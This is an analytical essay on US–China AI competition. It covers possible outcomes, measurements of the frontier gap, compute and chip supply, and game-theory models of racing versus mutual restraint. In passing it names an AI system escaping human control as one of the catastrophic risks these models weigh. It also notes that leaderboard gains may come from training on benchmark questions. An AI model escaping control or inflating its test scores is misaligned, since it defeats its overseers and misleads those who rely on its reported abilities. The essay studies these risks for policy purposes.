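# How US–China competition over artificial intelligence could settle in the long run

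## The possible outcomes and where the two countries stand

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are some months ahead of Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing has spent large sums on making its own. The competition may have no end point and no winner, although people usually call it a race. The two countries could compete for decades, divide the world's customers between them, agree to hold back, or end the contest in a disaster that neither wanted.

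Whether any of these outcomes would last depends largely on whether it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. For example, when everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if everyone sat, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing.

A stable outcome need not be good, since everyone in that concert hall would prefer that the whole audience sit. It need not be peaceful either. Two armies can face each other across a border for decades, with shootings every year, because whichever withdrew first would leave itself open to attack.

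### Five outcomes

Under one-sided dominance, one country gains a lasting lead that lets it set terms for the other. The trailing country's best models would fall further behind each year, and its government would accept conditions on trade or weapons that it had earlier refused. The losing side would strongly dislike this, but the outcome would last because that side could do nothing to improve its position.

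Managed rivalry is prolonged competition without a winner, in which deterrence and some agreements keep both sides within limits. Year after year, the news would look much like that of 2026, with new models from both countries every few months, new trade restrictions and retaliation, continued meetings between officials, and incidents that end in talks.

In a world of two AI spheres, the United States and China would each supply its own part of the globe with an AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that together deliver AI. A hospital in one country would run American models on American chips, a hospital across the border would use the Chinese equivalents, and switching would be slow and expensive. Today the two stacks are intertwined. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes American hardware that helps Chinese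 models spread. Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, point out in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* that Airbnb's customer service relies on Alibaba's Qwen model and that 286 Chinese companies list their shares on American exchanges. They doubt that either country could finish the race without the other's capabilities.

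Mutual restraint means that both countries hold back the most dangerous AI development. The visible signs would be companies that have the chips and money to build a larger model but do not build one, and some form of inspection that lets each government check on the other. By September 2026, the idea had supporters on both sides of American politics. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, made reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any American slowdown. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, proposed that the two governments begin by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing research.

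In a breakdown, the competition ends through war or through a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes everyone's control. Breakdown is an event, not an equilibrium that the countries stay in because the alternatives are worse. Some other arrangement follows it, possibly one of the other four on worse terms.

These outcomes can overlap. Two AI spheres could exist within a managed rivalry, for instance. The cost of switching suppliers would keep customers in their sphere, while the two governments' fear of each other would keep the rivalry managed.

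### The frontier gap

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the frontier gap is the time by which one country's best models trail the other's. The gap matters most to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If AGI is close and reaching it first brings a large and lasting advantage, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, but such a lead would matter very little if AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did.

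Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The comparison roughly approximates the gap between the two countries, since the leading open-weight model is Chinese and the leading proprietary one is American. It would overstate the gap if a Chinese company kept a better model closed. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was by then at 368.

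The three-month lag depends on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had offered paid access to the model since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from that date gives a lag of only 52 days. Willison also reported a score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which uses a different index. Kimi's score of 55 made a Chinese model second in the world on that index at the time, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other American flagships at 53.

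Other tests put China further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as proprietary models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap in ability to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5.

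The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test beforehand. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because models were trained on the questions or on similar ones. If so, public leaderboards understate how far behind the trailing models are.

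The smallest estimate of the American lead comes from votes by ordinary users. On Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index. People with everyday questions may well not notice a difference that would be decisive in hacking or AI research. The largest estimates are measured in months. Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026, put the lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that it may reach nine months at most.

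The estimates range from under two months to about ten. The low ones come from broad public tests run just after a Chinese release, and the high ones come from harder or more secret tests. The high estimates are probably the better guide to who could first reach a dangerous capability.

All of these comparisons cover only models the public can use. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In a contest for AGI, the gap that matters is between the companies' best internal systems, and outsiders cannot measure it. Comparisons of public models could overstate or understate this gap, but there is some reason to expect it to be larger than the public one, because Chinese companies compete for users by publishing their strongest work and American companies have less need to.

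### Compute, chips, power and use

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States has a clear and growing lead in it. Epoch estimates that the United States acquired 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share was about 10 percent. It had 18 percent of the chips, but many of them were weaker types. These numbers are consistent with Wang's estimate that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. Of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, three were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

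These counts have limits. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Those records leave out chips made and packaged in China, and they place smuggled chips in the wrong country. Smuggling is substantial. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Liang's ranking covers sites that hold only about 27 percent of the world's AI compute. The location of a data centre also does not determine whose models run in it, as Bresnick's example shows.

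Even so, a company can match a rival's test scores and still lack the compute to serve that rival's customers or to run thousands of copies of its own model on research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models within the year, and argued that this would matter less than America's far larger stock of chips. The prediction was premature on most of the measures above, but the argument has held up better. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

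China is responding by making more chips. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives the fullest figures. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Chinese foundries hoped to go from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Most of these figures are plans. They are also counts of units, not measures of performance, and a single Chinese chip remains well short of Nvidia's best. Huawei tries to offset this by wiring hundreds of chips into one system. The gain in market share may partly reflect the fact that Nvidia is no longer allowed to sell its best chips in China.

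China is strongest in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and over four years it has built as much as the whole American grid. About four-fifths of the 2025 addition was solar and wind, which deliver their full rated power only part of the time, so the capacity figures somewhat overstate China's advantage. They also reflect how much electricity China could use, not how much its AI industry does use. American data centres consumed 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones about 140, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. China has power available but too few chips to use it. The United States may soon be short of power instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, and called the country's lead fragile because of grid capacity,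 permits and political opposition.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, is the hardest thing to compare. CSIS compared three surveys that contradict one another. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. In McKinsey's, from March 2025, the two regions were about level, at 56 and 57 percent. In Microsoft's, from November 2025, 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI, compared with 26.3 percent of working-age Americans, though China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million. These figures don't show how much users benefit from AI. Factory robots are easier to count, and in 2024 China had about two million in operation to America's 394,000.

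Surveys of American AI use also don't show China's contribution, because many American firms build on Chinese open-weight models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from any other model family.

### What the two governments say they want

In a 2019 essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, later President Biden's deputy secretary of state and national security adviser, argued for managed rivalry with China as a goal. They wanted the United States to seek "a steady state of clear-eyed coexistence on terms favorable to US interests" rather than hope for a final victory like the end of the Cold War. Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND, who quotes the passage in Engelsberg Ideas' *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*, finds much of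 it correct but thinks it does too little to limit the competition. He argues that officials with no picture of how the rivalry might end cannot tell which contests matter, so they fight all of them. He gives the example of technology, where Washington promised strict controls on a small number of militarily useful goods and then widened the list each time China found a way around it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has another aim, given in the opening words of its title, *Winning the Race*. It seeks to do this with fewer rules for data centres and more electricity to run them. In a speech reported by ThePrint, President Trump said the country would do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Winning could mean a permanent lead in capability, which would be one-sided dominance. It could also mean selling more AI abroad than China does, which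 would be compatible with two spheres or with a rivalry that never ends. In practice, American technology policy has been less single-minded. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described it as divided between striking deals with Beijing and enforcing the chip controls strictly, and considered a middle path the most likely result.

Beijing's stated aims are mostly about putting AI to use. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 call for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chan lists manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services among the fields where China wants to use AI, and robotics is a priority of the latest five-year plan. The plan also calls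 for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American-led controls, above all in semiconductors, where Chan compares the state's effort to the Manhattan Project.

China has also made proposals for international AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes the use of technological monopolies to obstruct others, an implicit criticism of American chip policy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. There is little in either proposal about who should lead, but both would give China a larger say in the rules and appeal to countries that fear dependence on American suppliers.

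Chan says Beijing's policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive and are not trying to build AGI, although some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about it. Several prominent Americans hold a similar view and question their own country's focus on AGI. CSIS cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who think AGI has distracted American firms while China gets on with applications. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is running towards the wrong finish line.

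Chan's own explanation gives a reason to doubt this reading. Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, efficient and widely used models partly because the government wants them to, and partly because they lack the chips and capital for anything else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives the same two causes. The companies may therefore change their focus if they get more chips and capital. The chip programme would support a bid for AGI as well as it supports factories and hospitals, so its existence does not show which goal China is pursuing. Official silence about AGI is also weak evidence, since even the best American systems are partly hidden from public view. Stronger evidence would come from what a Chinese laboratory did with as much compute as it could use, but none has yet had that much.

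## When racing is the rational choice and when restraint is

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Strategists have used it to analyze arms races since the early Cold War, and several researchers have applied it to AI over the past decade. Their models usually treat the United States and China as two players with two options each, and assign a number to how much each player likes each possible result. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the models are still useful because they show which beliefs would lead a sensible government to race and which would lead it to hold back.

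People who think it would be too risky for either country to stop usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects in separate rooms. Whatever one suspect does, the other does better by betraying him, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In the AI version, betrayal means building faster and less carefully. Both countries might prefer a slower race, but each would speed up whether or not the other did.

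### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when this description fits. In their model, two countries choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which moves effort away from reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them then builds AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, everything it expects to gain from inventing and using AGI. The other receives B, the value of using AGI after its rival has built it.

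If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents the dangers of hurried AGI, such as new biological weapons, a system that nobody controls, or a war between great powers.

Each country's expected payoff is the average of A and B, weighted by its chance of getting each, minus c if either country accelerates. If both countries are careful, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c, and its careful rival expects xA + (1 − x)B − c. If both accelerate, neither gains an advantage, and each expects 0.5A + 0.5B − c.

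Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and a careful country has a 30 percent chance of beating a hasty one. The four possible results are below, with the American payoff listed first.

| United States | China | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 4.8, 7.2 | 3.8, 6.2 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7.2, 4.8 | 6.2, 3.8 |
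| Accelerated | Accelerated | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

With c = 1, the United States gets 7 if both countries stay at baseline and 7.2 if only it accelerates. If China accelerates, the United States gets 4.8 at baseline and 6 by accelerating. Accelerating is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries accelerate and get 6 each, although each would get 7 if both stayed at baseline.

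With c = 2, accelerating against a careful China brings the United States 6.2, less than the 7 it gets from joint restraint. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, since neither country gains by being the only one to accelerate. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, joint restraint and joint acceleration, and both countries prefer the first.

The dividing line comes from subtracting what a country gets at baseline from what it gets by accelerating, while its rival stays careful:

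(1 − x)A + xB − c − (0.5A + 0.5B) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in the country's odds multiplied by the difference between coming first and coming second. In the example, this is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c and a coordination game if c is larger. So whether racing is rational depends on how much a country can improve its odds by hurrying, how much better it is to be first, and how dangerous hurrying is.

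Joint acceleration is an equilibrium on both sides of this line, however large c is. Once China has accelerated, the United States loses c whatever it does, and accelerating still adds 1.2 to its payoff. At c = 1,000, the United States would get −994.2 by staying at baseline and −993 by accelerating, so it would accelerate.

That result depends on an assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations, that one hasty country does all the damage and a second adds none. Suppose the second raises the cost to each country by 2. With c = 1, joint acceleration would be worth 4 to each, less than the 4.8 that a country gets by staying careful against a hasty rival. Each country would then want to do the opposite of the other, a situation known as chicken. With c = 2, baseline would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so the race would no longer be an equilibrium.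 The fixed cost suits a danger such as a single system that escapes control. A cost that grows with the number of racers suits accidents, leaks of dangerous capabilities and military crises, which become more likely as more people hurry.

In a coordination game, each government must also guess what the other will do. Suppose c = 2 and the United States sees an even chance that China will hold back. Baseline then gives it 5.4 on average and accelerating gives 5.6, so it should accelerate, even though joint restraint is stable and better for everyone. Restraint is the better choice only if the chance that China holds back is above 60 percent, which is the gain from accelerating divided by c. If c were 12, the threshold would be only 10 percent. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough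 that the other is constrained too. By the same arithmetic, fear of AGI can partly make up for a lack of confidence. Two mildly worried governments would need very good inspections, but weak ones could be enough if both were badly frightened.

### Playing the game more than once

Governments revise their plans every year, so modeling the competition as a single choice is not very realistic. In ordinary game theory, repetition makes cooperation easier as long as nobody knows which round will be the last, because each player can punish cheating later. If the players know which round is last, both cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, since both will cheat in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

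AGI ends the game, but nobody knows when it will arrive. Abraham and colleagues therefore have the two countries choose in every round whether to stay at baseline or accelerate, and let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in that round. Until it arrives, the countries collect interim returns, such as better products and weapons. Each gets C per round if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

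Cooperation can then rest on punishment. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both countries stay at baseline until one of them accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Keeping such an agreement is worth

0.5A + 0.5B + [p/(1 − p)]C

where p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement collects F once and D in every later round, and its better odds of being first help only if AGI arrives in the very round in which it cheats.

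This example uses the earlier numbers with c = 1, which made a one-time choice a prisoner's dilemma, and sets C = 1, D = 0.8 and F = 2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 16 and breaking it is worth 14.4. If the chance is 80 percent, keeping it is worth 7.25 and breaking it is worth 7.4. With these numbers, the agreement holds only while AGI is less than 50 percent likely to arrive in the current round, because a country that expects to win before the punishment starts has little reason to fear it.

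This is the usual argument that agreements will fail just when they matter most. It is a good argument, but it depends on c being small. Suppose c = 2 and neither country can punish the other, so each picks a speed and keeps to it. The temptation to accelerate then comes from the interim returns. Against a careful rival, accelerating is worth 24.2 and restraint 16 if AGI is 10 percent likely in each round. If AGI is 80 percent likely, accelerating is worth 6.7 and restraint 7.25. A government in this position would race for years to get better products and weapons, and would want to stop only as AGI came close. A short timeline therefore makes restraint harder for governments that mostly want the prize, but can make it easier for those that mostly fear the danger.

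When AGI is far off, the agreement also requires C to be larger than D, meaning that two careful countries do better in the meantime than two hasty ones. Abraham and colleagues leave this open. The condition is probably false for much of AI, because faster progress in drug discovery or software benefits both countries. It is more plausible for weapons, where each side's spending largely cancels out the other's. An agreement limited to the most dangerous uses therefore looks easier to sustain than one that slows AI in general.

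### Models that reach other answers

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and a country must decide whether to deploy its AGI before its rival does. Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy and is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first. The loser gets nothing, and in a disaster each country loses 100. Deploying first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13. Letting the rival deploy is worth −20, because a disaster does the same harm whichever country causes it. A rational country therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss.

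The expected harm from disaster, 20, is the same for the winner and the loser, so it does not affect a country's choice between the two positions. In this example a country deploys first if the system is worth more than 1.25, whether the harm from a disaster would be 10 or 100. Counting that harm, it should not deploy unless the system is worth 3.75 in the milder case or 26.25 in the worse one. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

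This is similar to a result in the RAND model. There too, c doesn't affect the American choice once the rival has accelerated, which is why joint acceleration persists at c = 1,000. But the RAND model also includes a case in which the rival holds back, and in that case c matters a great deal. Tan removes that case by assuming that if one side doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan explains the difference by describing the RAND model as a model of the period before a race begins. The suicide region therefore shows how bad things become without an agreement, but it can't show that an agreement would fail, because Tan's model assumes there is none.

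Tan's comparison also assumes that the rival would otherwise deploy an equally risky system now. If the rival were a year away, the leader could spend that year on safety research and reduce the danger. Tan accepts this and says that reliable monitoring would let a leader with a comfortable margin slow down. But monitoring could also set off a sprint later, when the trailing country learned that its rival was about to finish.

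In the model, the incentive to race grows if each country thinks its own engineers are more careful. Suppose a government believes its system is 80 percent safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster costs 100, being first is worth an extra 10 because it keeps the rival from deploying. The more a government fears disaster, the more reason this gives it to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of American AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

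Tan's remedies either put more of the risk on the winner or narrow the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards. One is a penalty that falls only on a country that deploys an uncertified system. In the RAND example with c = 1, a private penalty of 1.5 for accelerating would make baseline the better choice whatever the rival did. No court could enforce such a penalty against a great power, but a rival's hostility might have the same effect. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the United States could lower its risk of preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. The other remedy is to share the prize, though it is hard to imagine either government promising a large enough share. In the example above, countries would wait for the jointly best length of time if the loser received 40 percent of the prize when the harm from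 a disaster is 10, and about 49 percent when it is 100.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It models a race between two countries to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Each country can race or pause, and pausing means taking every precaution. Whatever they choose, one of them eventually wins. The winner's system is safe if that country paused, but if it raced, the system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both countries. The paper measures the harm from that catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which it sets at 1.

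Their formulas give how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a country to prefer pausing. In one case, the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires. Both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races. The lower threshold falls to 0.8 when the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize. It also falls to about 0.8 when the technology is more uncertain, because hurrying then does less to secure victory.

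In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can have a selfish reason to pause alone, which never happens in the basic RAND model or in Tan's. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the loss c if either hurries, even if the careful one finishes first. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses while its rival races may still win and give the world a safe system, so pausing alone offers some protection.

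The model probably makes restraint look somewhat too attractive, because it assumes that a paused country's superintelligence is perfectly safe. The 15 percent figure is also a judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. If the figure is 5 percent instead, the lower threshold for equal countries rises from 1.6 to about 2.9.

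Their argument that the world is approaching these thresholds is weaker. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, that year's international declaration at Bletchley Park, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but it reveals very little about Chinese leaders, and none of it shows that a government would give up a chance of winning.

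*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends restraint, with a simpler model. The model includes an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, which it values at zero. A country that builds alone either wins or destroys everyone. If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, building alone is a losing bet once the chance of ruin exceeds 10 percent. If ruin is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has the same two equilibria as the RAND coordination game.

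The essay replies to two writers who think agreements are hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. A country without AGI cannot strike back after its rival switches one on, so Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

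In reply to Ash, the essay argues that 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks ruin is exactly as bad as victory is good. How bad it would be to lose does not affect the threshold, because a country that cheats on a joint pause gives up a world in which nobody has lost. In the RAND model, by contrast, one country always gets AGI, so the gap between first and second place matters even when both countries are careful.

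This is a good reply to Ash's arithmetic, but the essay's title claims too much. By the essay's own formula, the race is a prisoner's dilemma for a government that puts the chance of ruin at 2 percent and thinks ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state, but that too holds only for states with certain beliefs. The essay also doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner. Even in a stag hunt, a government that fears a breakout should race, and the essay concedes that verification is the hard part.

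Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also compare the competition to a stag hunt, but in their version the reward for cooperating is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as escalation after one side overestimates a threat. Cooperating to prevent mistakes requires much less of either country than a halt to superintelligence, and a country that cooperated while the other cheated would lose much less.

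Root, also at RAND, considers a different option, sabotage, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The analysis begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

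Repetition helps cooperation in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues but harms it in Root's. This is probably because sabotage in Root's model leaves the victim weaker in the next round, so striking early benefits the attacker for longer, whereas hasty development in the RAND model does the rival no lasting damage. Accumulating risks change the result because each further step in the race makes things worse for the country that takes it, as in the example where a second hasty country added 2 to the cost.

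### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these models have a single finish line, and their results depend heavily on the prize for crossing it first. The two countries' public models are somewhere between two and ten months apart, by the estimates in the previous section. If China could build its own AGI a few months after the United States, being second might be worth nearly as much as being first. In the RAND example, when B rises from 4 to 8, the gain from accelerating falls from 1.2 to 0.4, and c = 1 is then enough to make joint restraint stable. The argument for racing therefore depends on a short lead becoming a lasting one. A late finisher also brings dangers. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, a possibility their model leaves out.

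AI may also improve for decades without ever crossing a decisive threshold. China's published plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not separate invention from adoption. If there is no decisive threshold, only the interim returns matter. Two countries that both gain from faster progress would then have little reason to restrain it and no prospect of a final victory.

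The effect of equality between the players is less obvious. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that the closer a contest over powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes, because cooperation would preserve the existing balance of power. Roussel and colleagues write that the two sides are most tempted to sprint when they are level. Roussel and colleagues' formulas support both of these seemingly conflicting claims.

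Suppose again that the winner takes everything, but that one country has a 90 percent chance of winning if both pause. The leader is willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. The trailing country has only a 10 percent chance if it pauses too, but about 33 percent if it races while the leader pauses. It will join the pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. For equally matched countries that ratio is only 1.6, so they can both pause with less fear of catastrophe. But they could also end up racing each other at any ratio below 8.9, whereas the 90 percent favourite would pause even against a racing rival once the ratio passed about 1.

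China trails on the measures in the previous section, so whether a joint pause held would depend on its fears. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The formulas also suggest that China would resist a pause that froze the American lead, because it would have to give up the most and would gain the least. Washington could seek China's agreement by sharing some of the benefits or by making racing less attractive to China.

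The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. In both countries, however, private companies build the leading AI systems and compete with domestic as well as foreign rivals. An American laboratory that slowed down would lose customers to another American laboratory within weeks, whatever China did. Some Chinese companies also seem keener on AGI than their government is, and Roussel and colleagues mention an Alibaba plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The two countries could therefore race without either government deciding to. Governments can regulate their companies, though, so private ownership would not make a pause impossible if both governments wanted one. Elections also matter, because they give an American president reason to care more about the next four years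 than about the long run.

The most doubtful assumption in the RAND model is that both countries see the same payoffs. Suppose Washington puts c at 2 and Beijing puts it at 1. China will then accelerate whatever the United States does. Knowing this, Washington has to choose between payoffs of 3.8 and 5, so it accelerates too. Joint restraint fails because one government is less worried, even though the other wanted it.

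Restraint can fail even when both governments are worried enough. If each privately puts c at 2 but believes the other puts it at 1, each expects the other to accelerate, so both accelerate. They need to share a view of the danger and know that they share it, which Abraham and colleagues call common knowledge.

Warnings about the dangers of AGI are weak evidence of what a government believes or plans. In every version of the table, each country does better when its rival holds back, whatever it does itself. With c = 1, a United States that accelerates gets 7.2 if China stays at baseline and only 6 if China accelerates too. Each government therefore has reason to warn the other about AGI whether or not it believes the warning. Each would learn more from steps that a government planning to race would be reluctant to take, such as admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres or leaving chips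 idle where the other side could count them.

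## Whether a lead can grow into lasting dominance

The case for racing is strongest if whoever reaches AGI first can stay ahead permanently. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme version of such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a definition of it as a lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". One-sided dominance requires a smaller lead, since a country can set terms for its rival without governing anyone else's territory.

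People who expect a lead in AI to grow into lasting dominance usually argue that more compute lets a country's laboratories run more experiments, which lead to better models. Those models speed up AI research, so the country pulls further ahead, until its lead gives it a much stronger economy and military. If any of these steps fails, the leader may have only a better product for a while.

### From chips to better models

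Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper built around two scenarios for that year, argues that a compute advantage compounds. Whoever has more chips can run more of the trials needed to find better algorithms, which in turn get more out of every chip. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 percent as much processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would hold back companies that sell cheaper alternatives to its models.

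*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the case in more detail, though the group would rather see both countries stop racing. The group estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, and expected little change through 2027. But a model's quality depends on how many chips a single project can use. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American one. America's fivefold advantage would shrink to between 1.5 and two times, which is partly why the group expected China to be only three to six months behind. If China's share is nearer 10 percent, as in Epoch's count of compute added since 2022, the same concentration would leave the American project with two to three times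 as much compute as the Chinese one.

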